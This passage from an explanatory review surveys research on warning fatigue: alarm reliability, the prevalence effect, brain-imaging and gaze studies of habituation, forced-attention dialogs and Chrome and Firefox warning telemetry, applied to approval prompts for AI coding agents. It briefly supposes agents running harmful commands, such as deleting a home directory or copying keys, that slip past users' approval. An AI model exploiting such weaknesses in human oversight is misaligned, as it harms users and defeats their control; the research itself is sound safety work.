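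False alarms also seemed to make students rely less on the aid's silence. When the false-alarm-prone aid was silent, students tracked the target less accurately than those with a perfect aid, presumably because they kept glancing at the gauge even though their aid never missed a failure. Under Meyer's distinction, false alarms should affect compliance but not reliance. The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues fits Meyer better. Students almost always trusted a green light when at least 86% of green lights were correct, however many false alarms they had seen. But these students had no gauge to watch, so any doubts could not show up as extra monitoring.

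The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of false alarms from the effects of interruptions. The aid prone to false alarms gave 72 spoken alerts in 80 trials, while the miss-prone aid gave 8. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that so many interruptions could be disruptive in themselves. The estimates are also rough because each group had only eight students.

The comparison also measures performance on two tasks and doesn't account for the severity of the harm. False alarms may disrupt a developer's concentration more than misses do, but a single miss can let an agent delete the developer's home directory. The result supports counting the attention lost to false alarms, but it doesn't establish that an agent's harness should be set to allow more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

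### The 70% figure

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined the available experiments to estimate the reliability below which people would do better without an aid. Their estimate of about 70% is now a common rule of thumb. Reliability here means the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those in which it correctly stays silent.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the figure. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and gave each a score, such as 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, 0 if there was no significant difference and −1 if they did significantly worse. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

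Other estimates differ. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, the threshold is around 75%, and people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it. Rein and colleagues repeated the synthesis using measured effect sizes instead of scores, because the scoring method counts a result just short of statistical significance as zero. They dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They estimated the threshold at 65%, with an interval from 39 to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped.

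The evidence that an unreliable aid makes people perform worse is weaker than either interval suggests. In the reanalysis, only 2 of the 12 studies found that people did worse with an aid. One was the journal version of the Dixon experiment, and the other was a similar flying task from the same research group. Rein and colleagues point out that they could not have found a crossover without these two studies. In one visual-search experiment, people using an aid that was right 67% of the time did about three standard deviations better than people without one. The 70% figure is perhaps best taken as a rough guide for people who must watch an unreliable aid while doing a demanding task.

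Reliability is also easy to confuse with positive predictive value, and the two can differ greatly when dangers are rare. The filter in the earlier worked example classifies 95% of actions correctly, which easily passes the 70% test, but only 1 in 56 of its prompts is for a harmful action. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a harness that never prompted would be right 99.9% of the time.

Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with a tool that warns air traffic controllers about aircraft on conflicting paths. The tool looked reliable enough when they counted many non-conflicts on which it had correctly stayed silent. When they counted none, its reliability fell below their confidence interval. They also looked for a threshold in positive predictive value, which would have been more useful for judging prompts, but found no dependable relationship between that value and performance.

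So these studies don't show what share of prompts must be real before people will pay attention. The setting also matters, since field evidence from air traffic control showed no cry-wolf effect despite a high rate of false alerts.

### The prevalence effect

Alarm experiments apply to a harness that prompts only when a filter suspects danger. A per-action approval prompt appears for harmless and harmful commands alike, so its appearance doesn't indicate danger. The user has to find the danger unaided, much as an airport screener looks for a weapon in one bag after another.

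People searching for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered images and missed a much larger share of the targets when these were rare than when half of the images contained one. Sawyer and Hancock later reported a similar effect with email, where people caught a smaller share of malicious messages when these were uncommon.

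Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgements, offers one explanation. Suppose that each command gives the user an impression of danger that varies from case to case. For harmless commands the impressions are centred on 0, and for harmful ones on 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The user denies any command whose impression exceeds some threshold. If the aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible, and p is the share of harmful commands, the best threshold is

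1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p)

As p falls, the threshold rises, because a command that seems worrying is more likely to be one of the many harmless ones. The following rates are calculated for an ideal user, not measured in an experiment.

| Share of commands that are harmful | Best threshold | Harmful commands approved | Harmless commands denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 2% |
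| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

This user is equally attentive in every row and equally able to tell harmful commands from harmless ones. The misses increase only because the user needs more evidence before saying no. A high miss rate alone therefore doesn't show that someone has stopped reading.

Being right as often as possible is a bad aim when the errors have such different consequences. If approving a harmful command is 99 times as bad as denying a harmless one, the best threshold at 1% prevalence falls back to 1.0. The user then approves only 16% of harmful commands but also denies 16% of harmless ones, which is about 16 needless refusals in every 100 commands. Few people would keep refusing that often for long, and the agent would get much less done.

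People may also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Being stricter about doubtful commands won't help users who stop reading before they reach the doubtful part. Raising the stakes is a natural remedy when users' threshold for judging a command dangerous is too high, but users who stop early need a prompt that puts the dangerous detail where they will see it even if they look only briefly.

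In none of these alarm experiments were real dangers as rare as they are among everyday prompts. Bliss's least reliable alarm was true 25% of the time and Manzey's 10%, while in the example of a harness that prompts for every action, 1 prompt in 1,000 flagged a real danger. In Dixon's experiment, the gauge failed on half of all trials. Some agent experiments now directly compare common and rare harmful actions.

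The participants were also mostly students playing for small sums, at most €15 in Manzey's first experiment. An engineer with access to a company's database has much more to lose and might take more care. But Dixon's students saw the screen flash red after every mistake, and Manzey's heard a buzzer during practice. Someone who approves a command that quietly copies their keys gets no such signal, so they are less likely to learn that the approval was a mistake.

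## Brain-imaging and eye-tracking studies of habituation

Someone who approves a dangerous command after many harmless ones may have read it and misjudged it, or may have hardly looked at it. The alarm experiments mostly recorded people's answers, which don't show which happened. Most early research on computer security warnings had the same limitation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven earlier studies, seven of which only inferred habituation from what people did or said. In one of the seven, by Krol, Moroz and Sasse, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those who ignored it later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. Such self-reports are weak evidence of habituation, because it is involuntary.

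A group at Brigham Young University tried to observe habituation more directly, using brain imaging and eye tracking. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood flow, which indirectly show how active each part of the brain is. An eye tracker counts fixations, the brief pauses when the gaze rests on one spot. People unconsciously make fewer fixations on a picture they have seen before.

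### Telling habituation from tiredness and choice

Vance and colleagues explain habituation with dual-process theory, an older psychological account. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it and automatically compares later warnings with it. The response weakens when a warning matches the model, but attention returns when it doesn't, which psychologists call sensitization. The model also fades during a break from the warning, so a familiar warning should seem partly new again the next day.

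Tiredness and a deliberate decision to ignore warnings should leave different traces:

| Observation | Habituation | Tiredness | Decision to ignore warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response weakens with repetition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Response recovers after a night without warnings | Partly | Yes | No |
| Response returns when only the warning's appearance changes | Yes | No | No |

A decline in response is therefore weak evidence of habituation on its own. Recovery overnight counts against the explanation that people have decided to ignore the warnings, because sleep gives them no new evidence about whether the warnings are true. If people respond again when the colour or shape changes, that counts against tiredness. These signs aren't conclusive, since a person who has decided to ignore a familiar warning may still look at an unfamiliar one to find out what it is.

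### Brain activity and gaze over five days

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, compared conventional warnings with "polymorphic" ones, which change their appearance each time they are shown. Their abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2015) reproduced in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, reports a dramatic drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centres after only the second exposure to a warning. The polymorphic warnings resisted habituation better, both in brain scans and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

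*From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) appears to give a fuller account of the same imaging work, which had 25 participants. The researchers tested 12 ways of varying a warning and found that four held attention best: adding a symbol such as an exclamation mark, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle as it appeared, and making it zoom in.

All of this took place in a single session, so it couldn't show whether attention recovers. In the 2018 study, Vance and colleagues scanned 16 people on five consecutive days, but a scanner fault left usable data from only 15. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each. Of these, 80 were static warnings (20 warnings, shown four times each) and 80 were polymorphic warnings (another 20, each shown in four variations). The rest were pictures of ordinary software, 20 of which were new that day.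 The new pictures were a check on tiredness, because a tired participant's brain should respond less to them too.

Habituation appeared in both measures. The average number of fixations per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, the number fell by about a quarter of a fixation with each repetition, or roughly three quarters between the first and fourth showings. By the next day it had risen by 0.37, about half of that loss.

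Vance and colleagues also report that this overnight recovery shrank over the week, but the evidence is weak. Their test statistic for the gaze data is 2.64, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level in a standard test. In the scans, recovery was no longer significant by the fifth day, but there was no significant trend from one day to the next.

In the scans, the two kinds of decline also appeared in different brain regions. Activity in the visual areas on both sides of the brain fell as a warning was repeated within a day, then partly recovered overnight. The decline from day to day appeared in the insula, a region beneath the surface of each hemisphere.

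Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in fixations but did not stop it. Within a session, fixations fell by about 0.20 per showing for polymorphic warnings and 0.31 for static ones. That difference is roughly a third, and across the week it was about a fifth. Overnight recovery was no greater for polymorphic warnings. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) stresses that the polymorphic advantage lasted all five days. This paper seems to describe the same experiment, and if it does, the four imaging papers probably draw their data from two small groups of volunteers from one laboratory.

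The small samples matter more for some findings than for others. The basic effect of repetition is large, and Vance and colleagues calculated from a pilot study that four participants would be enough to detect it. The difference between static and polymorphic warnings is subtler, and that calculation doesn't cover it. They searched the scans for brain regions that responded differently to the two types, then used the same scans to test the difference in those regions, which tends to exaggerate effects. Even so, seven of the eight regions had p-values between 0.02 and 0.08, which is weak evidence. The gaze results are more reliable because they draw on nearly 12,000 viewings, although these came from only 15 people.

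A drop in visual activity is also weak evidence about judgement. The brain responds less to almost any picture it has seen before, including one the person recognises. A developer who has read the same test command a hundred times needs less effort to understand it. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has already decided how to respond to a warning could give it less attention and still obey it.

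The scanner task was also unlike an approval prompt. Participants rated how serious each warning was, mainly to keep them engaged. They couldn't dismiss a warning before its three seconds were up, whereas a developer can click "Allow" on a real prompt in half a second. On the fifth day, participants still fixated on each warning for about 2.1 of the three seconds.

The speed of the decline is more informative. If attention drops at the second showing, people have had little chance to learn that the warnings are false, so distrust can't easily explain the drop.

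### Three weeks of app permissions

Vance and colleagues' second experiment measured whether people obeyed warnings on their own phones. The researchers built an Android app store and told students it had no connection with the research team. On each of 15 weekdays, the students had to install three apps from a list of ten and rank them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had already passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. Their instructions also stated that anyone who reviewed too many apps with these permissions might not receive course credit.

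Of 134 students, 102 took part long enough to be included. Of these, 55 saw a static warning, which always looked the same, and 47 saw one that varied among 16 designs. Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the three weeks, students who saw the static warning refused 55%, and students who saw the polymorphic warning refused 76%. The students still seemed to know which permissions were risky. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones.

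Rest helped here too. After a break of a day or more, the odds that a student refused a risky app were about 2.2 times as high as without one. The margin of error is wide, from almost no effect to a fivefold increase.

None of the risky apps did any harm, so the students may have learned to treat the warnings as false alarms. Vance and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that the risky apps were just as harmless in the polymorphic group, where adherence stayed higher. Because they assigned the designs at random, this is a good argument that the warnings' appearance caused the 21-point gap at the end. It doesn't explain why adherence in the polymorphic group still fell by 11 points. Those students may have habituated too, though more slowly, come to distrust the warnings, or grown impatient, since each time they refused an app they had to find another to finish the day's task.

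Novelty may not have produced the whole gap. Half of the polymorphic designs involved animation, which may hold attention even when it is familiar. A third group shown the same animated warning every time would have settled the question. The equal starting rates suggest, though, that eye-catching designs made little difference at first.

Changing a warning's appearance may only postpone the decline in adherence. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each additional polymorphic warning lowered the log-odds of refusal a little under half as much as each additional static one. If that trend continued, adherence to the polymorphic warning would fall to 55% after roughly 140 to 180 warnings, compared with about 70 warnings for the static one. This projection is rough, because three weeks of data can't establish whether the decline would continue or level off. The difference amounts to several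 weeks for a phone user who sees five warnings a day, but it may be a few hours for someone whose agent shows hundreds of prompts in a session.

Agent users also get much less practice at refusing than participants in the phone experiment did. More than a third of the warnings in that experiment listed a risky permission, presumably a far higher share than among everyday approval prompts. In Anthropic's test, testers caught few of the planted commands, even early in a session.

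### Carry-over from ordinary notifications

Phones and computers constantly show notifications unrelated to security, and people habituate to those too. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and one fMRI experiment, and finds that this habituation carries over to security warnings. The effect is weaker when warnings look different from notifications or require a different kind of response. The paper argues that because the carry-over happens unconsciously, it may affect even people who can easily tell a warning from a notification.

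Users respond better to warnings that look different from the notifications, which helps to rule out tiredness as the explanation for poor responses. A user worn out by notifications should respond poorly to any warning, whatever it looks like, while habituation should spread mainly to warnings that resemble the notifications.

If this applies to approval prompts, a developer may be partly habituated to an agent's prompts before seeing the first one, because desktop software has trained them to click through small boxes with an "OK" button. The agent's own prompts would then add to that habituation.

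*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by Kim and Wogalter in which people grew less alert to a warning design they saw repeatedly. A new design made them more alert, but their habituation returned when the old design did. A distinctive prompt for dangerous actions might therefore get more attention without restoring attention to the ordinary prompt.

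### Warnings that interrupt another task

People can also miss a warning the first time it appears if they are busy. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, studied this with 24 people in a scanner. Participants first learned which app permissions were malicious and had to pass a quiz on them. They then memorised seven-digit codes and answered permission warnings, with 18 warnings in each of three conditions.

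Participants disregarded a warning, meaning they acted against what they had learned, 22.9% of the time when it appeared while they were holding a code in mind. The rate was 8.8% when the warning appeared after they had recalled the code, and 7.4% when they had no code to remember. The last two rates did not differ significantly, so delaying the warning until the task was over removed nearly all of the task's effect.

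Activity in the medial temporal lobe, which helps people retrieve facts from memory, was lower when the warning interrupted the task. Participants whose activity fell further also tended to do worse on the interrupting warnings. Jenkins and colleagues report that the change in activity accounted for about 27% of the variation in the change in performance. With only 24 participants, that estimate is very imprecise (95% interval about 2% to 58%). The errors are better evidence of the effect than the brain activity that might explain it.

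The researchers then ran an online experiment with 856 workers from Mechanical Turk, who watched a short video, summarised it and copied a confirmation code to another page. Each worker saw a copy of a real Chrome browser prompt for permission to remove unwanted software once, at one of nine moments.

| When the message appeared | Share who never responded |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
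| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24% |
| Just after the video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| On moving to a different site | 46% |
| While moving the mouse to close the page | 74% |
| While typing the summary | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the confirmation code | 87% |

Habituation to this message can't explain the differences, because nobody saw it twice and Jenkins and colleagues randomly assigned when it appeared. Some moments left people less time to respond, but the researchers adjusted for how long the message stayed on screen.

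The table counts responses regardless of whether people chose well. Jenkins and colleagues counted a click on "Dismiss" as a response because some people in a pilot test had dismissed the message, suspecting that it was itself malicious. A busy user with an agent waiting is more likely to click "Allow" hastily than to leave the prompt alone. In the study, mouse records showed that people who answered at busy moments moved the pointer faster and more directly, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less thought.

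A prompt is therefore fairly well timed if the developer is watching the agent and waiting for it, but badly timed if they have turned to other work. Many people use an agent so that they can do something else. Delaying the prompt until a natural break in that work would help them read it, but the agent would be idle until then.

### Dialogs that force attention

Another approach is to leave the warning's overall appearance alone and block the risky button until the user has had a chance to notice the text that matters most. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues built five dialogs of this kind:

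- A yellow highlight spread from words in the risky option to the key text over two seconds.
- The key text disappeared, then returned a few letters at a time over four seconds.
- Users had to sweep the mouse pointer across the key text.
- Users had to retype the key text, and the dialog did not let them paste it.
- A small extra window asked users to look at the key text and click "OK".

In each case the block began only when the pointer moved over the risky button. Users could close the dialog or choose the safer option at any time, so only people about to take the risk had to make the extra effort.

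Bravo-Lillo and colleagues first tested the dialogs on people who didn't know the study was about security. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to review three online games. The third game was on a site the researchers secretly ran, and it appeared to need a Microsoft browser plugin. An imitation Windows dialog requested permission to install the plugin. For some participants, the dialog gave the publisher's name as "Miicr0s0ft". In a second experiment, a dialog requested access to all the user's files and folders, far more than a game needs.

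The most effective designs cut the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half. The effect was statistically significant in the first experiment and of similar size in the second, which had fewer participants. Each person saw the dialog only once, so these results reflect any habituation they already had from years of using computers.

In a third experiment, the researchers deliberately habituated participants by showing them the same dialog many times. The designs drew attention to text that was irrelevant to the decision. The text then changed to include information participants needed. This was a harsh test because the text had been useless until then. People whose dialogs blocked the risky button were still two to three times as likely to notice the change when it first appeared as people with an ordinary dialog.

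The absolute numbers are less encouraging. In Vance and colleagues' summary of the experiment, only 14% of users recognised the change immediately. If that is the rate for the ordinary dialog, the better designs reached between 28% and 42%, and most people still missed the change.

Everyone in the third experiment had seen many repetitions, so it could compare the designs after heavy exposure but couldn't measure how much attention each had lost. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) returned to the experiment and compared four levels of exposure. According to Vance and colleagues, showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed the change by about two-thirds. That is strong evidence that repetition itself does harm, although boredom with a dull online task may have contributed. The exercise was short, so it doesn't establish how months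 of daily use would affect any of the designs.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected the retyping dialog to be quite annoying and suggested it for decisions where a mistake would be especially serious. They included it partly to find out how much any design could achieve, because they assumed nobody could retype the text without reading it.

These dialogs also require the designer to know in advance which text matters. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues chose an installation dialog because the publisher's name was the only field that could reveal something suspicious. In an agent's approval prompt, the dangerous part could be a single character anywhere in a long command, or in a script that the prompt doesn't show. Sweeping the pointer across `rm -rf ~` would make a developer look at the tilde, but only a developer who knew that it stands for the home directory would have a reason to stop.

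## Browser warnings measured in everyday use

Some Chrome and Firefox users agree to send usage statistics, called telemetry, to the browser's maker. Telemetry records when a warning appears and whether the user proceeds. Researchers have used it to study how people respond to warnings during their own browsing.

### What certificate and malware warnings mean

When a browser opens a secure site, it must confirm that it has reached the real site and not an impostor on the network. The site's server presents a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identities of websites. The browser checks that the signature leads back to an authority it trusts, and that the certificate names the right site and has not expired. If any check fails, the browser cannot confirm the server's identity, so it shows a warning instead of the page (Acer, Stark and colleagues,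 2017, *Where the Wild Warnings Are*). The current version of this technology is called TLS, but most of the studies use its older name, SSL.

A certificate warning therefore means that someone between the user and the site could be intercepting the connection, not that the site itself is dangerous. Felt and colleagues mention an attack on Facebook users in Syria, allegedly by the country's telecom ministry, and others on users of Google and GitHub in China. Usually, though, an administrator has forgotten to renew a certificate, a laptop's clock is wrong, or a hotel's Wi-Fi network is redirecting the browser to its login page. Acer and colleagues estimate that browsers show hundreds of millions of certificate warnings a month when there is no attack.

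A malware warning is based on direct evidence about the site. Google's Safe Browsing service scans the web and keeps a list of sites that spread malicious software or steal passwords, and both browsers check pages against it. The list is rarely wrong, though it can include a reputable site that attackers have broken into. Chrome still lets people proceed. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues explain in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that a determined user might otherwise switch the service off or open the page in an unprotected browser.

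### From the laboratory to 25 million warnings

Early laboratory studies suggested that certificate warnings hardly worked. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), which Akhawe and Felt summarise, Sunshine and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information online and showed them a certificate warning as they did so. On a bank's site, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through, as did 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a more elaborate warning. On a university library's site, the rates were 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3. The same researchers also surveyed 409 people about these warnings, and fewer than half said they would continue.

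Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that 80% of Firefox 3.5 users clicked through the warning on the bank's site. They concluded that the laboratory setting had inflated the click-through rates in both studies.

Akhawe and Felt's telemetry from the spring and early summer of 2013 was more encouraging. It gave these click-through rates:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
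| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users turned back at every kind of warning except Chrome's certificate warning. The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable because it comes from only 10,976 warnings, shown to people testing pre-release versions, whereas Akhawe and Felt recorded 16.7 million certificate warnings in Chrome.

People who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning did so quickly. Of these clicks, 47% came within 1.5 seconds, while it took 3.5 seconds for the same share of people who turned back to leave the page. Speed also varied with the type of error:

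| Certificate error in Chrome | Share of warnings | Click-through rate | About half of responses came within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 s |
| Certificate names another site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 s |
| Certificate expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 s |

Users clicked through the most common error fastest and most often, which Akhawe and Felt interpret as a sign of warning fatigue. But they compared types of error and couldn't follow individuals over time, because most people had seen too few warnings. Chrome also didn't save users' decisions at the time, so some of the quick clicks probably came from people returning to a site they knew, such as an office server with a certificate the company issued itself. Someone who dismisses that warning in one second every morning may be right to do so. An expired certificate, by contrast, may surprise people because the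 site worked the day before.

Other details suggest that some users did read the warnings. Chrome described the specific error in the warning's main text, and click-through varied by 24 percentage points with the type of error. Firefox showed the description only in a later dialog, where users confirmed their decision 78% to 88% of the time across error types. That dialog also had a box, ticked by default, to remember the exception permanently. In 21% of cases, users who had decided to proceed were still wary enough to untick it.

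Technical skill didn't reliably make people more cautious. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, though Linux gives no special protection against a fake login page. But Windows users had the higher rate for Chrome's malware warning. Akhawe and Felt assume that Linux users are more technical on average, but had no direct measure of skill.

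### Why Chrome users clicked through more often

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested whether the warnings' designs explained the 37-point gap between the browsers. For ten days in August 2013, Chrome randomly assigned some users to its usual certificate warning or one of six alternatives, and the researchers counted responses to 130,754 warnings.

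Three of the alternatives added a picture of a policeman, a criminal or a red traffic light to Chrome's warning. The pictures made almost no difference, although earlier research had found that people behave more responsibly near images of watching eyes. Click-through was 67.9% for the usual warning and between 66.5% and 68.9% for the illustrated ones. A close copy of Firefox's warning lowered it to 56.1%. Removing the human figure from that copy, or restyling it in Google's colours, changed the rate by less than half a percentage point.

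The copy also made people click twice to proceed, but 98% of those who made the first click made the second. A more complicated step may stop more people, since Akhawe and Felt had found that 15% of Firefox users turned back at a final pop-up with technical details. Chrome's copy lacked that pop-up. After adding its estimated effect, Felt and colleagues attribute between 12 and 20 of the 37 points to design.

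Part of the remaining gap may come from how the browsers worked rather than how people judged warnings. Firefox remembered exceptions, so its users did not have to click through again for the same site. Chrome did not let users proceed on some important sites, such as PayPal, which removed from its statistics some of the warnings people would be most likely to obey. Akhawe and Felt calculate that these blocked sites could account for up to 15 points. On the highest estimates, design and the blocked sites together would explain nearly the whole gap, so little of it would be due to Chrome having more reckless users.

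### Trust in familiar sites

Chrome's daily click-through rate for malware warnings ranged from 7% to 37%, although the warning had not changed. Almuhimedi and colleagues examined nearly 3.9 million of these warnings from early 2014 and checked whether each blocked site was already in the user's browsing history. People clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about sites they hadn't visited.

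The daily swings came mostly from familiar sites, where the click-through rate ranged from 15.6% to 54.3%. The researchers couldn't fully explain these swings. The proportion of familiar sites among those blocked did not predict the day's rate, but news coverage may have contributed. In February 2013, when a compromised advertising network set off warnings on YouTube and ABC News, click-through fell from 15% to 8% while reporters were advising people to heed the warnings.

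Almuhimedi and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers what they would do if Chrome blocked a page. In one version of the survey, 37% said they would proceed to YouTube, but only 3% to an obscure blog. Many reasoned that a site as well known as YouTube would not carry malware, so the warning had to be a mistake. In another version, people could open pages with more information before deciding. Those who did were just as likely to proceed, and complained that the pages were too general or too long.

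These users still noticed the warning, but they gave more weight to their years of safe visits to the site. That reasoning is sensible unless someone has broken into the site. A more noticeable warning wouldn't correct this mistake, but an explanation that reputable sites can be compromised might.

### The 2015 redesign

In 2015, Felt and colleagues described a redesigned certificate warning that they wanted people to understand or, failing that, obey. They replaced a paragraph about certificates and operating systems with the heading "Your connection is not private" and one plain sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards.

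The researchers compared the new wording with the text from four browsers, using 7,537 survey responses. Asked what might happen if they ignored the error while checking email, 49.2% correctly answered that a hacker might read it, while the rest answered that their computer might get malware. That was better than the old Chrome text's 37.7%, but random guessing would have scored 50%. When the warning concerned a bank's site, only 18% picked bank statements as the information at risk. Most chose an answer that included the documents on their own computer, which a certificate problem doesn't expose. Respondents were better at judging when a warning was likely to be a false alarm. They rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site, which is correct because banks seldom misconfigure their certificates.

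To increase adherence, Felt and colleagues used what they call opinionated design, which steers people towards the safe choice even if they read nothing. A bright blue button took the user back to safety, and the link for proceeding stayed hidden until the user clicked "Advanced". A randomised trial in pre-release versions of Chrome separated the words from the design:

| Text | Visual design | Adherence |
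|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text, which had slightly improved understanding, raised adherence by about one point. The new design raised it by another 26 points. Because the design changed the button's colour and hid the link at the same time, the trial can't show how much each change contributed.

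Adherence rose from 37% to 62% when Google released the grey version to everyone, and was still 61% several months later, so novelty is unlikely to explain the increase. But most Chrome users saw one certificate warning a month or fewer, whereas the volunteers in the brain-imaging study saw 160 warnings a day. The result shows that a good design can keep working when warnings are rare, but we can infer little from it about warnings that appear many times an hour.

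### Whether a click-through was a mistake

Chrome's statistics did not include the site's address or any sign of whether an attack was under way. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell real attacks from false alarms, or say whether people obeyed the new warning more often during an attack.

This matters because false alarms are so common. Suppose that 1 certificate warning in 10,000 concerns a real attack, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that people respond the same way whether or not there is one. The researchers recorded 20.2 million warnings in the weeks after the redesign. With a 25-point rise in adherence, people would have turned back from about 500 more attacks and about 5 million more harmless pages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the attacks would do and how badly people needed the pages, which is Herley's question about users' time.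 Some specialists would still welcome the lost visits, because they give site owners a reason to fix their certificates.

People who turn back at a warning aren't always safe, because they may open the same page in another browser and still count as having obeyed. Felt and colleagues saw no complaints on Chrome's help forum from people who couldn't find the hidden link to proceed, but they couldn't count those who switched to another browser.

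Malware warnings are easier to judge because the Safe Browsing list is so accurate that nearly every click-through exposes the user to a dangerous site. The exceptions include some Chrome warnings about trusted pages that only loaded an advertisement from a listed address.

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (2018), Reeder and colleagues surveyed people who had just seen a real warning and concluded that further progress would come from clearing up many smaller, situation-specific misunderstandings. That is consistent with the confusion over what data is at risk and the trust in familiar sites. It also fits how rarely modern browsers show warnings. If people see about one a month, habituation has little chance to become the main problem, so its apparent absence among browser users doesn't mean that agent users won't become habituated.

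### Removing false warnings at the source

Redesigning a warning does not change the number of false alarms. Acer and colleagues tried to reduce that number by finding out what caused the errors. Chrome users who volunteered for the project sent in 361 million error reports between April 2016 and March 2017. The researchers studied more than 2,000 reports by hand and wrote rules to classify the rest. To decide whether a website had caused an error, they checked whether Google's web crawler, running on a properly configured machine and network, had recently encountered the same error on that site.

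The rules matched nearly two thirds of the reports to a cause. About half of these errors came from misconfigured websites, and the other half from the user's device or network. On Windows, a wrong clock caused a third of all certificate errors by making valid certificates look expired or not yet valid. On Android, 36% occurred because the website did not send one of the intermediate certificates that link its own certificate to a trusted authority.

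Of the 100 misconfigured sites that produced the most reports, 65 belonged to governments. Acer and colleagues worry that false warnings on these sites train people to click through warnings where they pay their taxes.

Several causes had technical remedies:

- **Missing certificates.** Chrome for Android began fetching the missing certificate itself. By August 2017 this cause had fallen from 36% of certificate errors on Android to 3%.
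- **Wrong clocks.** Chrome replaced the security warning with a message telling the user to correct the clock. In 53% of the reports in which this message appeared, the user had changed the clock before dismissing it, compared with 3.9% when a generic warning appeared. Chrome at first recognised only 68% of clock errors, but checking the time with a Google server raised this to 96% in a trial.
- **Wi-Fi login pages.** Chrome began testing a list of known login systems, so that it could ask more users to log in instead of warning them about an attack.
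- **Misnamed sites.** If a certificate was valid for a site's address without "www" but not with it, or the reverse, Chrome sent the user to the valid address. This affected only 1.8% of naming errors.

The researchers had to avoid helping attackers, who can make an interception look like an ordinary misconfiguration. Users therefore cannot click through the clock message and have to fix the clock before they can reach the site.

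Acer and colleagues expected the four changes to replace about a quarter of Chrome's certificate warnings. Some would disappear, and others would become instructions that the user could follow. If all the replaced warnings were false, the share of remaining warnings that signaled a real attack would rise by only a third, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 7,500. That improvement is useful, but a user would hardly notice it. The researchers did not test whether people paid more attention to the remaining warnings. They also could not measure how many of those warnings were real, since an attacker who controls the network can block the error reports.

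By then Chrome's adherence rate for certificate warnings was about 70%, according to earlier research that Acer and colleagues cite. Browser makers had changed both how the warnings looked and how browsers remembered users' decisions, so the improvement over the 30% that Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 can't be attributed to the visual redesign alone.

### Chrome's warning before insecure connections

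In October 2026 Google turned on a new warning for all Chrome users (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). Chrome now asks the user for permission before connecting to a page over HTTP, the older web protocol without encryption. An attacker on the network can read or alter what the user sees on such pages. Chrome had long labelled them "Not Secure" in the address bar, but the label was easy to miss and appeared only after the connection had been made.

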